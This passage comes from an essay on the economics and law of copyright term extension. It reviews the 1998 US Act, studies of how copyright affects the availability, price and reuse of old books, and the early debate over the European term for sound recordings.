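The costs of retroactive extension also start immediately. Owners charge more than the cost of making a copy, so some people go without a book they would have bought at a competitive price. At 7% interest, such a loss today is 224 times as large in present value as the same loss 80 years from now. The economists therefore attributed most of the Act's cost to existing works, even though extending their copyright produced no new works. They added that longer copyright could even reduce the number of new works, because a documentary maker who wants old footage may have to find dozens of owners and bargain with each.

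They said less in their brief about Congress's main reason for extending the term, which was the royalties that American copyright owners would earn in Europe. In a footnote, they described these royalties as a transfer from European consumers to American owners that would not lower prices in the United States. This is correct but incomplete, because a senator might well have seen the transfer as a reason to vote for the extension.

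### A reply from two economists

Liebowitz and Margolis (2005), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh In on Copyright*, accepted the arithmetic but disputed what the brief inferred from it. They argued that nobody had done the research needed to tell whether the extension was worthwhile, and that the backing of 17 famous economists had made the question look settled.

They objected mainly that the brief measured extra pay, while the public cares about extra works. If thousands of would-be novelists could hardly decide between writing and keeping their jobs, a tiny rise in pay might lead many of them to write. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of supply. An elasticity of 2 means that 1% more pay brings 2% more works. In addition, readers can enjoy an extra novel as soon as it appears, while the longer term does not raise the price of a new novel until some 80 years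 later. For future works, discounting therefore shrinks the harm from higher prices much more than it shrinks the benefit of extra works.

An invented example shows how much depends on the elasticity. Each year, a copyrighted book earns its owner $100 and gives its readers $50 of value beyond what they pay. Other people lose $50 of value because they would buy the book at cost price but not at the owner's price. These proportions follow from the simplest textbook model of monopoly, with a straight-line demand curve. For 1,000 books that authors would have written anyway, the public's loss during the added 20 years has a present value of about $2,400 at 7% interest. If the 0.33% rise in pay brings 0.33% more books, an elasticity of 1, readers get 3.3 extra books. Their $50 a year from each, starting immediately, is also worth about $2,400. The comparison leaves out the owner's profit on an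 extra book because that profit only just covers the cost of writing it.

In this example the extension breaks even at an elasticity of about 1, and the interest rate hardly matters because it moves the gain and the loss together. So Liebowitz and Margolis were right that a small rise in pay does not by itself show that a longer term for future works is harmful. But they offered no evidence that the elasticity is high. Telang and Waldfogel later estimated the elasticity in the Indian film industry, where video recorders and cable television let people watch films without paying between 1985 and 2000. Revenues for comparable films fell by a third to a half. The number of new films, which had grown steadily since 1960, fell markedly, implying an elasticity of between 0.2 and 0.7. At those elasticities, the extra books in the example would be worth roughly $500 to $1,700, against a loss of $2,400.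 American novelists may respond differently from Bombay producers, but on this evidence the longer term for new works looks like a small net loss. Some of the extra books would also take readers from other books, as Liebowitz and Margolis conceded was possible.

They also thought that the brief exaggerated the burden on later creators. Copyright covers an author's particular expression but not the underlying ideas, so the economist Russell Roberts could borrow the plot device of the film *It's a Wonderful Life* for a book about free trade. Fair use also allows some copying without permission, including for parody. When Alice Randall retold *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of the slaves, the owners of the original obtained an injunction that delayed publication, but an appeal court sided with Randall. These examples show that copyright leaves later creators free to use much of the existing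 culture. That freedom is less helpful to a documentary maker who needs the actual footage, however, and Randall had to win in court before she could use it.

Liebowitz and Margolis agreed with the 17 economists about the incentives from retroactive extension but defended the policy on other grounds, arguing that an owner can stop uses that would spoil a work for everybody else. They asked what would have happened to *The Grinch*, a film that cost over $125 million in 2000, if the character had appeared in cigarette advertisements or pornography just before its release. They compared old works without an owner to a lake that anyone may fish. But they admitted that studios make many expensive films from public-domain stories, and that economists did not know whether copyright would lead to more or better films. Their argument would also justify giving *Hamlet* an owner, so it sets no limit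 on how long copyright should last.

Finally, they disputed how quickly books lose their value. Most books never earn much, they argued, and a few successful titles bring in most of the money. Liebowitz had found that 41% of 236 titles from the 1920s, all either best-sellers or books reviewed in a leading digest, were still in print after 58 years. Among the 91 best-sellers, the share was 54%. This undermines the brief's suggestion that the true gain to authors must be far below 0.33%, at least for successful books. It does not raise the 0.33% figure, which already assumes that every book earns as much in its hundredth year as in its first.

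The brief's arithmetic still holds after the reply, and so does its claim that retroactive extension gives nobody a significant reason to create. But its conclusion about the longer term for new works required an estimate of elasticity, which the brief did not include. Even for new works, Liebowitz and Margolis did not seem to expect a burst of creativity, writing that "potential revenues in 2110 are probably not a big incentive" for Eminem or Shania Twain to make records.

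*Does decrease in copying cost support copyright term extension?* (2005) used a simulated market to test two of the Senate committee majority's arguments for a longer term. It found that cheaper digital copying justified a shorter term, and it gave partial support to the argument that people now live longer and have children later. These results depend on the modeller's assumptions about authors, so it helps to look at how much people created when the law changed.

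### What happened to films

Film studios are the most likely creators to respond to a distant reward. Trimble (2013), in *Are Copyright Firms Incentive Intermediaries?*, pointed out that most people who write on the subject assume a lone author, who may be unable to take seriously money due 70 years after her death. A company can plan further ahead and might pass on some of the extra value of a longer term by paying writers more or commissioning more work. Trimble found little evidence that companies do this, and some sign that they keep the money.

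Hui and Png, in *On the Supply of Creative Work*, counted feature films in 38 countries from 1990 to 2000. They first tested whether filmmakers respond to money, using ownership of video recorders as a sign of demand. In the United States, a 1% increase in recorder ownership was associated with about 12 to 15 more films a year, or roughly 1% of output, which suggests that filmmakers do respond.

Hui and Png's test of the 1998 Act was much weaker. It used 11 yearly figures for the United States, only two of them from after the law passed. The estimated effect was 69 extra films a year, but the 95% margin of error runs from about 390 fewer films to 530 more. The data could not support their conclusion that the Act looked like a giveaway to existing owners. American producers made 1,305 films in 2000, and if output rises in proportion to pay, the brief's figure of 0.47% for works made for hire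 implies about six more. The test was too imprecise to detect an increase of six films, or even 60.

*Copyright law and the supply of creative work* (Png and Wang, 2016) offers a better test because it covers more countries and more years. Png and Wang followed film production in 23 rich countries, 19 of which lengthened copyright at various dates between 1991 and 2005. Because the dates differed, they could separate the effect of a longer term from worldwide changes in the film business. They found no statistically robust evidence that production rose. Trimble had listed earlier work by the same pair among the few studies suggesting some increase, so the more favourable evidence did not hold up. Png and Wang thought films were a good place to look for an effect because they stay valuable for a long time and depend little on copying from earlier films. The study could still have missed a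 rise of half a percent, so its result is mainly evidence against a large increase.

### Copyright comes to Italian opera

We can't observe what would have happened without the 1998 Act, but Napoleon's campaigns in Italy created something close to an experiment on copyright. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyright and Creativity*, studied 2,598 operas composed in eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900. Lombardy and Venetia came under French influence early enough to adopt, in 1801, France's copyright law, which protected a work for the composer's life plus ten years. States that fell under French rule after 1804 received the new French civil code, which did not introduce copyright where none existed. This difference was due to the timing of battles and had nothing to do with music, and the number of new operas had followed similar trends in both groups before 1801.

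Without copyright, a composer was paid once, for the first production. A theatre in another city could bribe a copyist for the score, or hire a minor composer to rebuild the orchestral parts from the printed vocal score. After 1801, composers in Lombardy and Venetia could charge for repeat performances. The number of new operas a year in each of the two states rose by 2.2 more than in the other states. The earlier average was 1.4. Output still rose by 66% when Milan and Venice, the great opera cities, are left out. The new works also lasted better, judging by how many reached the Metropolitan Opera in New York in the twentieth century or were on sale on Amazon in the 2010s.

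The researchers found no sign that composers had moved to Lombardy and Venetia from elsewhere in Italy, which would have exaggerated the apparent effect of copyright. Some Italian composers did return from France and Austria, but those who had never left also wrote more.

The same states then lengthened the term from life plus ten years to life plus 30 in 1840, and output stayed at 5.6 new operas per state each year. In 1865 they extended it to life plus 40, and output fell to 5.1. Across Italy, states that extended an existing copyright to life plus 30 produced about two fewer operas a year than they had under their first copyright law. The number of popular operas also fell, so composers weren't simply writing fewer but better ones.

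Giorcelli and Moser say they are less sure about extensions than about the first law, because Italy was unifying at the time and much else changed. But unification also brought a boom in theatre building, which should have encouraged composers. They favour the explanation that few operas stayed on stage long enough to benefit from an extension. A typical composer was about 34 at a premiere and could expect to live another 29 years, so the original term already lasted some 39 years. Of 173 operas in a standard catalogue of notable performances, only 27 were still being performed by then.

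By the economists' formula, assuming level royalties and 7% interest, the 1840 extension raised the value of a typical composer's copyright by 5.6%. That is about 17 times the gain from the 1998 Act, yet the number of operas did not visibly increase. Nineteenth-century opera differs greatly from modern publishing, but the contrast within the Italian evidence is hard to dismiss. A first copyright law gave composers income when they needed it, while the later extensions mainly benefited heirs.

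### Eldred v. Ashcroft

Eric Eldred published old books free on the internet, and the 1998 Act stopped him from adding works from the 1920s as they reached their 75th year. He and the other challengers asked the courts to strike down the extension of existing copyrights. The Constitution allows copyright only for "limited Times" and states its purpose, to "promote the Progress of Science". "Science" then meant knowledge in general. Gordon (2002), in *Trading Gold for Dross*, describes the time limit as a main tool for making copyright serve the public.

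The challengers argued that a copyright term is not limited if Congress can lengthen it whenever it is about to end. They also saw copyright as a bargain in which the public grants a temporary monopoly in return for a new work, and said that a retroactive extension lengthens the monopoly without giving the public anything new. Finally, they argued that the Act restricted free speech.

The Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments in January 2003, by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that "limited" means confined within bounds, and that life plus 70 years has bounds even if Congress has moved them. She reasoned that every earlier extension had covered existing works, so authors had long known that the copyright they were promised included any years Congress might add. She also found that fair use and the freedom to reuse ideas gave speech enough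 protection in this case. On policy, the majority asked only whether Congress could rationally have believed that the Act served the purposes of copyright. It accepted the change in Europe, longer lives, new technology and the restoration of old works as sufficient reasons.

Such deferential review could do little about a one-sided hearing. Trimble notes that Ginsburg's opinion lists artists who had testified for the extension, including Bob Dylan and Quincy Jones, who had told Congress that providing for themselves and their heirs encouraged them to create. The majority would not fault Congress for believing them. It made no difference that the bill's sponsor had chaired the Senate hearing, or that the senators had called no economist. The 17 economists gave the Court the missing analysis four years after the law passed, but the Court did not think it was its job to weigh it.

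In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer asked whether the Act had a rational justification connected to the purposes of the copyright clause, and he examined the evidence for each justification more closely than the majority had. Using the economists' assumptions, he calculated that a 1% chance of earning $100 a year for 20 years, starting 75 years from now, is worth less than seven cents today. He doubted that such a sum would move any future Shakespeare or Hemingway. He also calculated that the new term gave owners more than 99.8% of the value of a perpetual copyright, and he called the term virtually perpetual. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately, mainly because the public got nothing in return for the retroactive extension.

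The majority had a good answer to the 99.8% figure. By the same method, the 75-year term set in 1976 was worth 99.4% of a perpetual one, and the 42-year term set in 1831 was worth 94%. If those figures made a copyright unlimited, Congress had been violating the Constitution since 1831. Ginsburg doubted that the founders had measured limited times with "the calculator rather than the calendar". Breyer's seven cents was a strong point about authors' incentives, which present value measures well, but present value is a poor measure of how long the public must wait. For a reader born in 1990, a book that becomes free in 2019 is very different from one that never does.

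The Court could have struck down the extension without choosing the length of copyright itself. Before the ruling, Karjala had urged it to look independently at the reasons Congress gave. He argued that the words "limited Times" exist to restrain Congress, and that they could not do so if Congress alone decided what they meant. He wanted the judges to strike down the Act and leave Congress free to pass a longer term for new works if it could find good reasons for one. The judges could have decided fairly easily whether a retroactive extension encourages creation, since even the brief's critics agreed that it does not. They would have had more trouble with the European royalties, which had persuaded many senators and which the economists had discussed only in a footnote.

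## What longer copyright does to the availability, price and reuse of old works

The 17 economists saw harm and almost no benefit in extending existing copyrights, because the works already existed. Several witnesses had told Congress that somebody still has to reprint, restore and advertise old works, and that nobody will do so without exclusive rights.

### The fear of neglect

Jack Valenti of the Motion Picture Association told the Senate committee in 1995, "A public domain work is an orphan. No one is responsible for its life" (quoted in a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship). *What Happens When Books Enter the Public Domain?* (Flynn, Giblin and Petitjean, 2019) collects similar statements from that year's House hearings. Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, testified that publishers "cannot risk investing in the work unless assured of exclusive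 rights". Bruce Lehman, the Commissioner of Patents and Trademarks, wrote of "ample evidence" that works become neither cheaper nor easier to find when copyright ends, but he cited none. *Books off the Shelf & the Problem of Copyright Term Extension* (Wang and Delvasto Perdomo, 2025) points out that Congress had used almost the same words as Peters to justify the 1976 Act.

The argument is another version of the free-rider problem. If a publisher pays to typeset and advertise a forgotten novel, a rival can meet the new demand with a cheaper copy. A publisher who expects this won't reissue the novel. The law professor Mark Lemley answered that nobody thinks shops will stock paper clips only if one company has the sole right to sell them.

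Flynn and colleagues consider the neglect argument less important than European royalties in the 1990s debate. But it helped supporters of the extension answer critics who said the public domain would suffer. If works without owners fall out of sight, the public loses little by waiting 20 more years for them. The Supreme Court accepted the argument as one reason Congress could rationally have had for the extension.

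The fear had some historical basis. Zorina Khan, whose research Flynn and colleagues summarise, studied American publishers in the period when American law gave foreign books no copyright. They hesitated to print a foreign book because a competitor could undercut them. They got round this by informally agreeing not to print one another's titles.

### Copyright that owners could renew for ever

The economist William Landes and the federal judge Richard Posner took the argument much further in *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright* (2003), where they proposed letting owners renew a copyright as many times as they liked, for a fee.

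Landes and Posner thought that reviving old works was risky. Suppose a publisher reissues five forgotten authors, hoping that one will sell. Without copyright, rivals can wait to see which one succeeds and reprint only that one, leaving the first publisher with the cost of four failures. A studio might likewise decline to add colour to an old film if its advertising would also help sell rivals' black-and-white copies. Landes and Posner had heard that Disney spent tens of millions of dollars refreshing Mickey Mouse for young children, and they doubted that it would do so if anyone could use the character.

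Landes and Posner's other argument was that a character might lose its value through overuse. A pasture without an owner gets overgrazed because each farmer ignores the harm to the rest. Reading a novel does not wear it out, but if some authors portrayed Mickey Mouse as a Casanova and others as cat food, the public might tire of him and his value might collapse. Landes and Posner did not want to press this too far, since Shakespeare seems to have remained popular despite appearing on T-shirts.

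The renewal fee was essential to the plan. Owners renewed fewer than 11% of the copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964, and of 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2001. With a short first term and a high renewal fee, most works would enter the public domain much sooner than they do now, while a few valuable ones might stay under copyright for centuries. A public register would show who owned them.

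Landes and Posner agreed with the 17 economists that extending existing copyrights imposes costs immediately, which makes it much harder to defend. They thought the cost of extending Mickey Mouse's copyright might well exceed the benefits. Their article therefore gives only limited support to the 1998 Act, which extended existing copyrights without a fee or a new register. They also hoped unlimited renewal would stop owners from lobbying for longer terms, but admitted that if it applied only to future works, owners of old works would still have strong reason to keep lobbying.

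### Why researchers compare 1922 with 1923

The copyright on a novel published in 1922, if renewed, expired at the end of 1997, after 75 years. The copyright on a 1923 novel was due to expire a year later, but the Act that Congress passed in October 1998 extended it to the end of 2018. For two decades, books published a few months apart had a different legal status for reasons unrelated to their quality, which economists call a natural experiment.

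The comparison has two flaws. The copyrighted books are newer, and newer books may suit modern readers better. Also, a book from after 1922 stayed in copyright only if its owner renewed it, while the books from before 1923 include all the failures. In a random sample, this selection makes copyright look better than it is. Lists of former bestsellers largely avoid the second flaw, because owners renewed almost all of them. In *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?* (Liebowitz, 2023), the economist Stan Liebowitz, who co-wrote the reply to the 17 economists, reports that copyright had lapsed on only three of 180 bestsellers from after 1922.

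### Which old books publishers offer

Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, was among the first to test the neglect argument. According to Flynn and colleagues, he looked up 334 novels from 1913 to 1932, mostly bestsellers. In 2006, publishers listed 98% of the public-domain novels as in print, against 74% of the copyrighted ones. The 20 novels in each group that were still most popular were all in print, but the public-domain ones averaged 29 editions and the copyrighted ones nine.

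Heald's later study, which drew more attention, used random ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions of books, to find 2,266 works of fiction on Amazon's website. Of these, 72% were in the public domain and 28% in copyright, according to *Heald (2014a)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of copyright research. The sample contained 38 books from the 1880s and only 25 from the 1980s, although publishers had issued seven times as many books in the 1980s.

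That result exaggerates the difference. Each edition has its own ISBN, so a randomly chosen ISBN is much more likely to belong to a book with many editions. Heald gave the example of *Paradise Lost*, which has 401 editions (in an article quoted on downes.ca, *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*). A critic on the blog The Illusion of More thought Heald had not allowed for this when he drew the sample (*Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright*). Public-domain books had about four times as many editions per title. Dividing their numbers by four, as a rough correction, cuts their share of the sample from 72% to about 39%. The 38 books from the 1880s become nine or ten, well below the 25 from the 1980s. But publishers issued so many more books in the 1980s that a book from the 1880s was still more than twice as likely as one from the 1980s to be on sale when Heald drew the sample.

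There was some demand for the books that had disappeared from Amazon's new stock, because second-hand dealers stocked many of them. To test this, Heald took 950 books that the *New York Times* had reviewed between 1930 and 2009, found 292 of them out of print, and searched for those on a second-hand website (Copyright Evidence, *Heald (2014b)*). According to the Jotwell review, iTunes sold almost all the popular songs of 1923 to 1932, while publishers offered fewer than 40% of the popular books of those years as e-books. The songs and books were all in copyright, so copyright alone cannot explain why the books were missing. Heald suspects that courts had read old contracts differently for songs than for books when deciding who could sell them in new formats.

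Flynn and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing the same books under different countries' laws. They chose authors who died between 1962 and 1967 and had entries in the Oxford companions to literature, such as Sylvia Plath, Aldous Huxley and Ian Fleming. In 2018, these books were out of copyright in Canada and New Zealand, where protection lasted for the author's life plus 50 years. Australia still protected them, because its term was life plus 70. In the United States, copyright status varied from book to book. The researchers recorded what commercial publishers offered to libraries through OverDrive, the largest supplier of library e-books. The prices below are calculated as if a library lends each e-book 13 times, the median in the researchers' earlier work.

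| Country | Status of the books | Titles offered | Average cost per loan (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Public domain | 599 | 0.96 |
| New Zealand | Public domain | 582 | 0.88 |
| Australia | Copyright | 551 | 0.99 |
| United States | Copyright | 276 | 2.02 |
| United States | Public domain | 245 | 0.64 |

Canadian and American libraries normally have almost the same choice of e-books, and so do Australian and New Zealand libraries. In a larger set of some 94,000 titles, the difference within each pair was less than 1%. But for the old authors, Canada had 15% more titles than the United States, and New Zealand had 5.6% more than Australia. New Zealand had every title available in Australia, plus twelve others.

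This is good evidence that publishers will invest without exclusive rights, but weaker evidence that copyright owners neglect their books. Canadian libraries could get 101 titles that American libraries could not, but 61 of these were by just four writers: Fleming, C. S. Forester, Evelyn Waugh and Somerset Maugham. Fleming's James Bond books were still well known, and the owners may have limited library access because they preferred to sell to individual readers, rather than out of neglect. The law also made no difference to most of the authors. For 135 of the 227 in the final sample, including five winners of the Pulitzer prize, no commercial publisher offered an e-book in any of the four countries.

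The advantage of the public domain also depends on how cheaply a small publisher can reach readers. In a post about a newer study of Finland and Sweden, Heald reports that Swedish public-domain books were no more likely to be in print than copyrighted ones. Of 109 Swedish titles on Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of free e-books, 21% were on sale as printed books, compared with 87% of 100 English titles. Small publishers could not use Amazon's self-publishing service to sell to Swedes or Finns, and Google had not scanned any major library in either country.

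### Are the free versions worse?

Audiobooks are a harder test for the public domain than e-books, because somebody has to read the whole novel aloud. *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter the Public Domain?* (Buccafusco and Heald, 2012) compared 171 public-domain bestsellers from 1913 to 1922 with 174 copyrighted ones from the next ten years. Audiobooks were available for 33% of the public-domain novels and 16% of the copyrighted ones, though some of the public-domain novels had only amateur recordings from the volunteer project LibriVox. Among the 20 most enduring novels in each group, all of the public-domain ones and 80% of the copyrighted ones had audiobooks. On CD, recordings of these public-domain novels also cost 24% less per minute than recordings of the copyrighted ones.

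Buccafusco and Heald also tested whether a novel out of copyright attracts shoddy work that damages its reputation. Volunteers recruited online listened to five-minute extracts and rated them from 1 to 6. Professional readings of public-domain novels averaged 4.30 and those of copyrighted novels 4.17, while amateur readings averaged about 3.55. The listeners then suggested a price for leftover paperbacks of the novel. Those who disliked a recording tended to suggest a lower price, but the suggested prices did not differ significantly between public-domain and copyrighted novels.

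Written Description (2012), a blog on patent and copyright research, praised the study but noted that it could have missed some harm. Anyone may publish an amateur reading of a public-domain novel, so bad readings of these novels will be more common in practice, and the experiment may have been too small to detect their effect on a novel's value. The blog also questioned whether audiobooks could show if the public tires of overused works, since people choose to listen to an audiobook but can't easily avoid a song or cartoon character that appears in many advertisements. Even so, the results don't support the idea that professionals produce worse versions of public-domain works.

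### What readers pay

A British law of 1814 offers an early test of how longer copyright affects prices. Until then, a book had 14 years of copyright, plus another 14 if its author was still alive. The new law gave every book 28 years, or the author's lifetime if that was longer. This doubled the term for books whose authors had died early and added much less for the others. *Dead Poets' Property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) compares the prices of the two groups. Books by dead authors became more expensive relative to the others, by about 43% according to Liebowitz and about 100% according to Flynn and colleagues. Publishers typically started at a high price and cut it as copyright neared its end, so a longer term let them keep the price up for longer. Liebowitz doubts that the figure applies today, because the main customers then were commercial lending libraries.

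The economist Imke Reimers compared Amazon's prices for former bestsellers published between 1910 and 1936 and found that copyrighted editions cost about 27% more than public-domain ones. She also found an average of 43.7 editions for each public-domain title and 7.4 for each copyrighted one. When Liebowitz reran her figures, he adjusted for page count and excluded second-hand copies, which earn copyright owners nothing. The difference fell to about 7%, too small to distinguish from chance. He does not deny that copyright raises prices, since he found a premium of about 20% in his own data for 2004. The premium was much larger for the best-selling quarter of editions, which made up nearly 99% of sales. He puts it at about 50% for those, but converting his estimate to a percentage the way he converts Reimers's gives 66%.

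The e-book prices in the table above also vary widely. American libraries paid about three times as much per loan for copyrighted titles as for public-domain ones, but these were different books, and owners had renewed the copyrights on the more valuable ones. Prices in Australia and New Zealand, whose lists were nearly identical, differed by only 11 cents a loan. Flynn and colleagues suggest that New Zealand may be too small for publishers to compete hard on price. Copyright seems to make old books more expensive, but how much more depends on the book and the size of the market.

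### Why copyrighted books sell more

Liebowitz objected mainly that the earlier research counted what publishers listed rather than what people bought. Small firms can now list a book and wait to print a copy until somebody orders one. One such company, BiblioBazaar, produced 272,930 titles in 2009. Of the 774 listed editions that Liebowitz checked, 480 sold no copies in 2004, and 311 sold none in 13 years.

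He took the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1895 to 1950 and looked up their sales in BookScan, which covers about 85% of American retail sales of printed books. The results for 2004 depend heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Public domain | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as in print | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Sold at least one copy | 41.1% | 47.5% |
| Average sales per title sold | 2,320 | 8,799 |
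| Median sales per title sold | 7.5 | 178 |

Public-domain novels led in listings, the two groups were about equal in titles that sold at all (the gap was not statistically significant), and copyrighted novels sold almost four times as many copies on average. Liebowitz thinks that owners advertise old novels and get them into shops and onto reading lists because they alone profit from the result, as Landes and Posner had predicted. If he is right, a book could have fewer readers after its copyright expires, even though its price falls.

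He considered two other explanations for the gap. Free e-books might have drawn readers away from printed copies of public-domain novels, but in 2004 hardly anybody read books on a screen, and the gap did not widen when e-readers became popular. The copyrighted novels were also newer, but within each group newer novels did not consistently sell better.

The fourfold figure is still fragile. The top 5% of titles accounted for 84% of all copies sold, and a difference in averages as large as the one in 2004 would arise by chance about one time in 13. The top seller that year was Pearl Buck's *The Good Earth*, which Oprah Winfrey had chosen for her television book club. The ratio stayed close to three to one in later years, but the novels were mostly the same, so those years add less evidence than they seem to. When Liebowitz compared only books published within six years of the dividing line,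 where age matters least, the public-domain novels had higher average sales. The advantage of the typical copyrighted novel is better established. It appears when he uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few bestsellers, and it persists among books published close to the line, though those samples are small.

Liebowitz had no data on advertising, so his explanation is only a plausible guess. Among paperback editions from small publishers, copyrighted and public-domain ones both averaged about 336 copies sold. Among those from major publishers, copyrighted editions averaged 28,241 copies and public-domain ones 1,768. Marketing would produce this pattern, but so would large firms tending to hold the rights to the most famous books. Some of the extra sales may also have replaced sales of other novels. If a reader buys a well-advertised book from 1931 instead of a book from 1911, the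 public gains little.

The measures also capture different things. An edition that sells no copies in a year benefits nobody that year, but a scholar can still order it. Sales show how many people a book reaches, and a few popular books dominate the total. Heald mostly asked whether a reader can get an obscure book, and Liebowitz whether a famous one reaches many readers. Both can be right, since exclusive rights may help a publisher promote *The Good Earth* while keeping other publishers from reissuing a book whose owner has lost interest.

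A calculation at the end of Liebowitz's article shows why lawmakers have to decide how to weigh owners' profits against readers' benefits. Reimers had estimated an old bestseller's yearly value to society by adding the two together. She got $12,532 for a public-domain title and $8,010 for a copyrighted one. Liebowitz argued that her method badly undercounted the top sellers. With BookScan's sales figures in her model, the copyrighted title came out ahead, at $28,664 to $18,461. But $22,377 of the copyrighted title's total was profit. Readers got $6,287 from it, about a third of what they got from the public-domain title.

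Part of that difference comes from free downloads, which Liebowitz thinks Reimers overvalued because many downloaders live abroad. If only half the downloads count, readers benefit about equally from either kind of book. Most of the case for copyright in this calculation therefore depends on treating a dollar of profit as worth as much as a dollar of benefit to a reader, which many economists do routinely but legislators don't have to.

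### Building on old works

Liebowitz left out people who want to make something new from an old work, and the evidence on such reuse favours the public domain more clearly. According to Copyright Evidence, Heald found that among songs 60 to 80 years old, films used three times as many public-domain songs as copyrighted ones.

*Does Copyright Affect Reuse?* (Nagaraj, 2018) studies how Wikipedia's volunteers used back issues of the magazine *Baseball Digest* after Google put them online in 2008. Issues from before 1964 were in the public domain because nobody had renewed their copyright, while later ones were still protected. Anyone could read both, but the volunteers drew much more on the public-domain issues. The difference was in pictures, not text, because an editor may restate a fact from a copyrighted article but may not copy its photograph. The effect was largest for pages about less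 famous players, and Nagaraj estimated that copyright reduced visits to the affected pages by about 20%.

*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) studies a Second World War programme under which the American government let publishers reprint German-owned science books without the owners' consent. Prices fell, and scientists cited these books more in new research than they did comparable Swiss books, whose copyrights the programme did not affect. The increase came largely from scientists at poorer institutions, who could now get the books. Copyright does not cover the ideas in a book, but these scientists needed a copy to learn them. This is strong evidence that expensive books hold back research, but the books were recent and useful, and a chemist in 1998 had much less need of a textbook from 1923.

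### Orphan works

Valenti called public-domain works orphans, but to copyright lawyers an orphan is a work still in copyright whose owner nobody can find. A publisher may have gone bankrupt, or a photographer may have died without telling the family about the photographs in the attic. Anyone who wants to use such a work cannot ask permission, and risks a lawsuit if an owner appears. Heald introduces the problem on the contents page of *Copy This Book!* with the famous 1932 photograph of workmen eating lunch on a girder high above New York.

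Longer copyright makes owners harder to find, because heirs multiply and records disappear. Flynn and colleagues suspect that uncertainty over ownership is one reason why American libraries had the fewest titles in their study. To find out whether a book from 1940 is out of copyright, a publisher has to search old renewal records, and a mistake can cost up to $150,000 in damages. The library exception in the 1998 Act did not help commercial publishers. In 2006 the Copyright Office proposed limiting what a user would owe if an owner turned up after a diligent search. The Senate passed a similar bill in 2008, but the House did not.

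Landes and Posner dismissed the cost of tracing owners as a superficial argument against long copyright, because they blamed the lack of a register and not the length of the term. They wrote that nobody could find Homer's heirs, but that finding the owner of a field would be just as hard without a land register. They would have required owners to renew regularly and report changes of address. An orphan work would then enter the public domain when a renewal fell due and nobody paid.

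### Since 2019

American works began entering the public domain again on 1 January 2019, starting with those published in 1923. A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh* entered the public domain in 2022, and a horror film with Pooh as a killer followed a year later. Landes and Posner feared roughly this kind of use of Mickey Mouse, but one film does not show that the original Pooh character has lost value.

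There is little systematic evidence so far. Wang and Delvasto Perdomo used Amazon data from 2015 and 2023 on books by winners of the Nobel prize for literature, and found that copyrighted books had fewer printed editions on average than public-domain ones. This agrees with Heald's results, but edition counts don't measure sales, so Liebowitz's question about sales remains open. Now that another year's works enter the public domain each January, researchers can run a better test by following the same book's sales, prices and adaptations before and after its copyright ends, instead of comparing it with an older book.

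Most works that enter the public domain are little known. About 22,000 works from 1930 did so in January 2026, according to *The Value of Public Domain Day* (2026), a post by Authors Alliance, a group that favours wider access to authors' work. Even generous lists of the notable ones contained only about a hundred. According to the post, Congress could have chosen in 1998 to give the extra 20 years only to owners who applied and paid for them. The Congressional Research Service's estimate of the revenue from a $100 fee implies about 754 renewals a year for books, music and films, or roughly 5% of those eligible by the post's calculation.

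Landes and Posner and many critics of the Act would have welcomed a fee. If Liebowitz is right about marketing, the works that benefit from having an owner are mostly among those worth $100 to somebody. The other 95% got 20 more years of copyright although their owners were unlikely to spend anything on them. Old films might be an exception, because they are expensive to restore. Heald, Flynn and colleagues, Reimers and Liebowitz all studied books or songs, so we can't tell from their results whether the Act led studios to restore more films.

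## European copyright in sound recordings: expert advice commissioned and overruled

The European directive of 1993, which supporters of the 1998 Act often cited, set the copyright term for authors across the European Union at life plus 70 years. Most member states had previously protected works for life plus 50, while Germany already had life plus 70. According to the preamble, people were living longer, so 50 years no longer covered two generations of an author's descendants, and a common term must not shorten the protection that owners already had in any country. Only the longest national term could meet that second condition, so it practically decided the matter. Readers in countries with the shorter term had to wait 20 more years for works to leave copyright, but the preamble does not treat their access as an established right, and it cites no study of how the change would affect prices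 or writing.

A record involves two copyrights. The copyright in the song belongs to the composer and lyricist, or to their publisher, and lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The copyright in the recording usually belongs to the record company. Performers have similar rights, but they normally sign most of them over to the company. The 1993 directive set the term for recordings at 50 years, generally counted from release. The recording of Cliff Richard's first hit, from 1958, would therefore be free to copy from January 2009, though anyone selling copies would still owe the songwriter a royalty. The record companies wanted 95 years, the figure usually given for the United States. This time, governments asked independent experts before deciding.

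### The Gowers Review and the Cambridge study

In December 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, commissioned a review of intellectual property law from Andrew Gowers, a former editor of the *Financial Times*. Gowers commissioned research and invited evidence from anyone, receiving 517 responses and a petition on recordings (Copyright Evidence). His report of December 2006 urged the European Commission to reject a longer copyright term for sound recordings (Intellectual Property Watch, *Key report urges UK government to boost IP enforcement and fair use*, 2006). The next day a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times* called for "fair play for musicians". It carried the names of more than 4,500 musicians, a few of whom were dead (WordDisk, *Gowers Review of Intellectual Property*). Gowers later said he had considered recommending a term of less than 50 years but thought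 it "politically prudent" not to (Out-Law, *Gowers considered cutting music copyright to under 50 years*).

For economic evidence, Gowers relied on the *Review of the Economic Evidence Relating to an Extension of the Term*, by Cambridge University's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law. Its researchers started with the record industry's own figures, from the accountancy firm PwC, which was working for the record companies' trade body, the British Phonographic Industry (BPI). PwC had assumed that owners would lose all their income from a recording once its copyright ended. Even on that assumption, 45 more years of copyright would add only £163 million in present value to the £8.5 billion that existing recordings were going to earn anyway, a gain of 1.9%. An extension of 20 years would add £156 million.

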